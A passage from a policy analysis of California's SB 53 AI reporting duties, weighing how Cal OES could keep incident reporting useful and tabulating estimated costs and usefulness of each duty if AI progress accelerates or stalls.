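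The agencies are the weaker point. If Cal OES receives the same uneventful summaries for three years, good analysts will look for more interesting work, and the state will have trouble justifying hiring replacements. The law could remain in force with nobody reading the reports. Companies will notice, and those that expect no questions will put less care into what they file.

Aviation's incident-reporting system has lasted partly because people keep using it between disasters. Pilots get protection when they report, and they read about hazards they could soon face themselves. Cal OES could build a similar audience by sending short, anonymous warnings to developers and to the businesses that run their models. The agency would need more reports than the current definition of an incident is likely to bring in. A broader definition would be easier to manage if AI progress stalls, because the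 same failures would keep recurring.

Fewer, better reports would also help. If progress clearly stalled, lawmakers could let companies file internal-use summaries twice a year and confirm in one page that nothing had changed, while keeping the full requirement for any new model that staff start using. Companies would have less work to do during a stall, and the full duty would return as soon as the stall ended.

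The table below shows how each duty fares if progress speeds up or stalls. The costs start from the earlier estimate of $1.7 million for one large developer under SB 53 with six releases a year, which includes work the company might have done anyway. In the faster scenario, releases and incident-tracking work both double, raising the total to $2.4 million. In the stalled scenario, the company releases two models a year, files summaries twice a year and spends half as long on its framework, which lowers the total to $1.2 million.

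| Duty | Path | Cost per year | Usefulness | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports | Acceleration | $900,000 | High for released models, but they miss the internal ones that speed up research | Good, because each release triggers a report |
| Model reports | Plateau | $150,000 | Low for minor variants; higher for followers that reach the frontier | Good |
| Internal-use summaries | Acceleration | $150,000, or $450,000 if monthly | Potentially the highest of the four, if they include capability data | Poor: one or more releases can pass between summaries |
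| Internal-use summaries | Plateau | $75,000 | Mostly repetitive, but could expose a stall that is only apparent | Adequate |
| Incident reports | Acceleration | $500,000 | High if the definition covers escapes that injure nobody; low as it stands | 15 days is tolerable; late detection is the larger problem |
| Incident reports | Plateau | $250,000, rising with use | High, because counts for an unchanged model become reliable | Good |
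| Yearly reviews | Acceleration | $250,000 | Companies revise sooner anyway; legislators get old news | Poor: five to nine releases a year at recent rates |
| Yearly reviews | Plateau | $125,000 | Low for companies; useful to legislators for spotting trends | Good |
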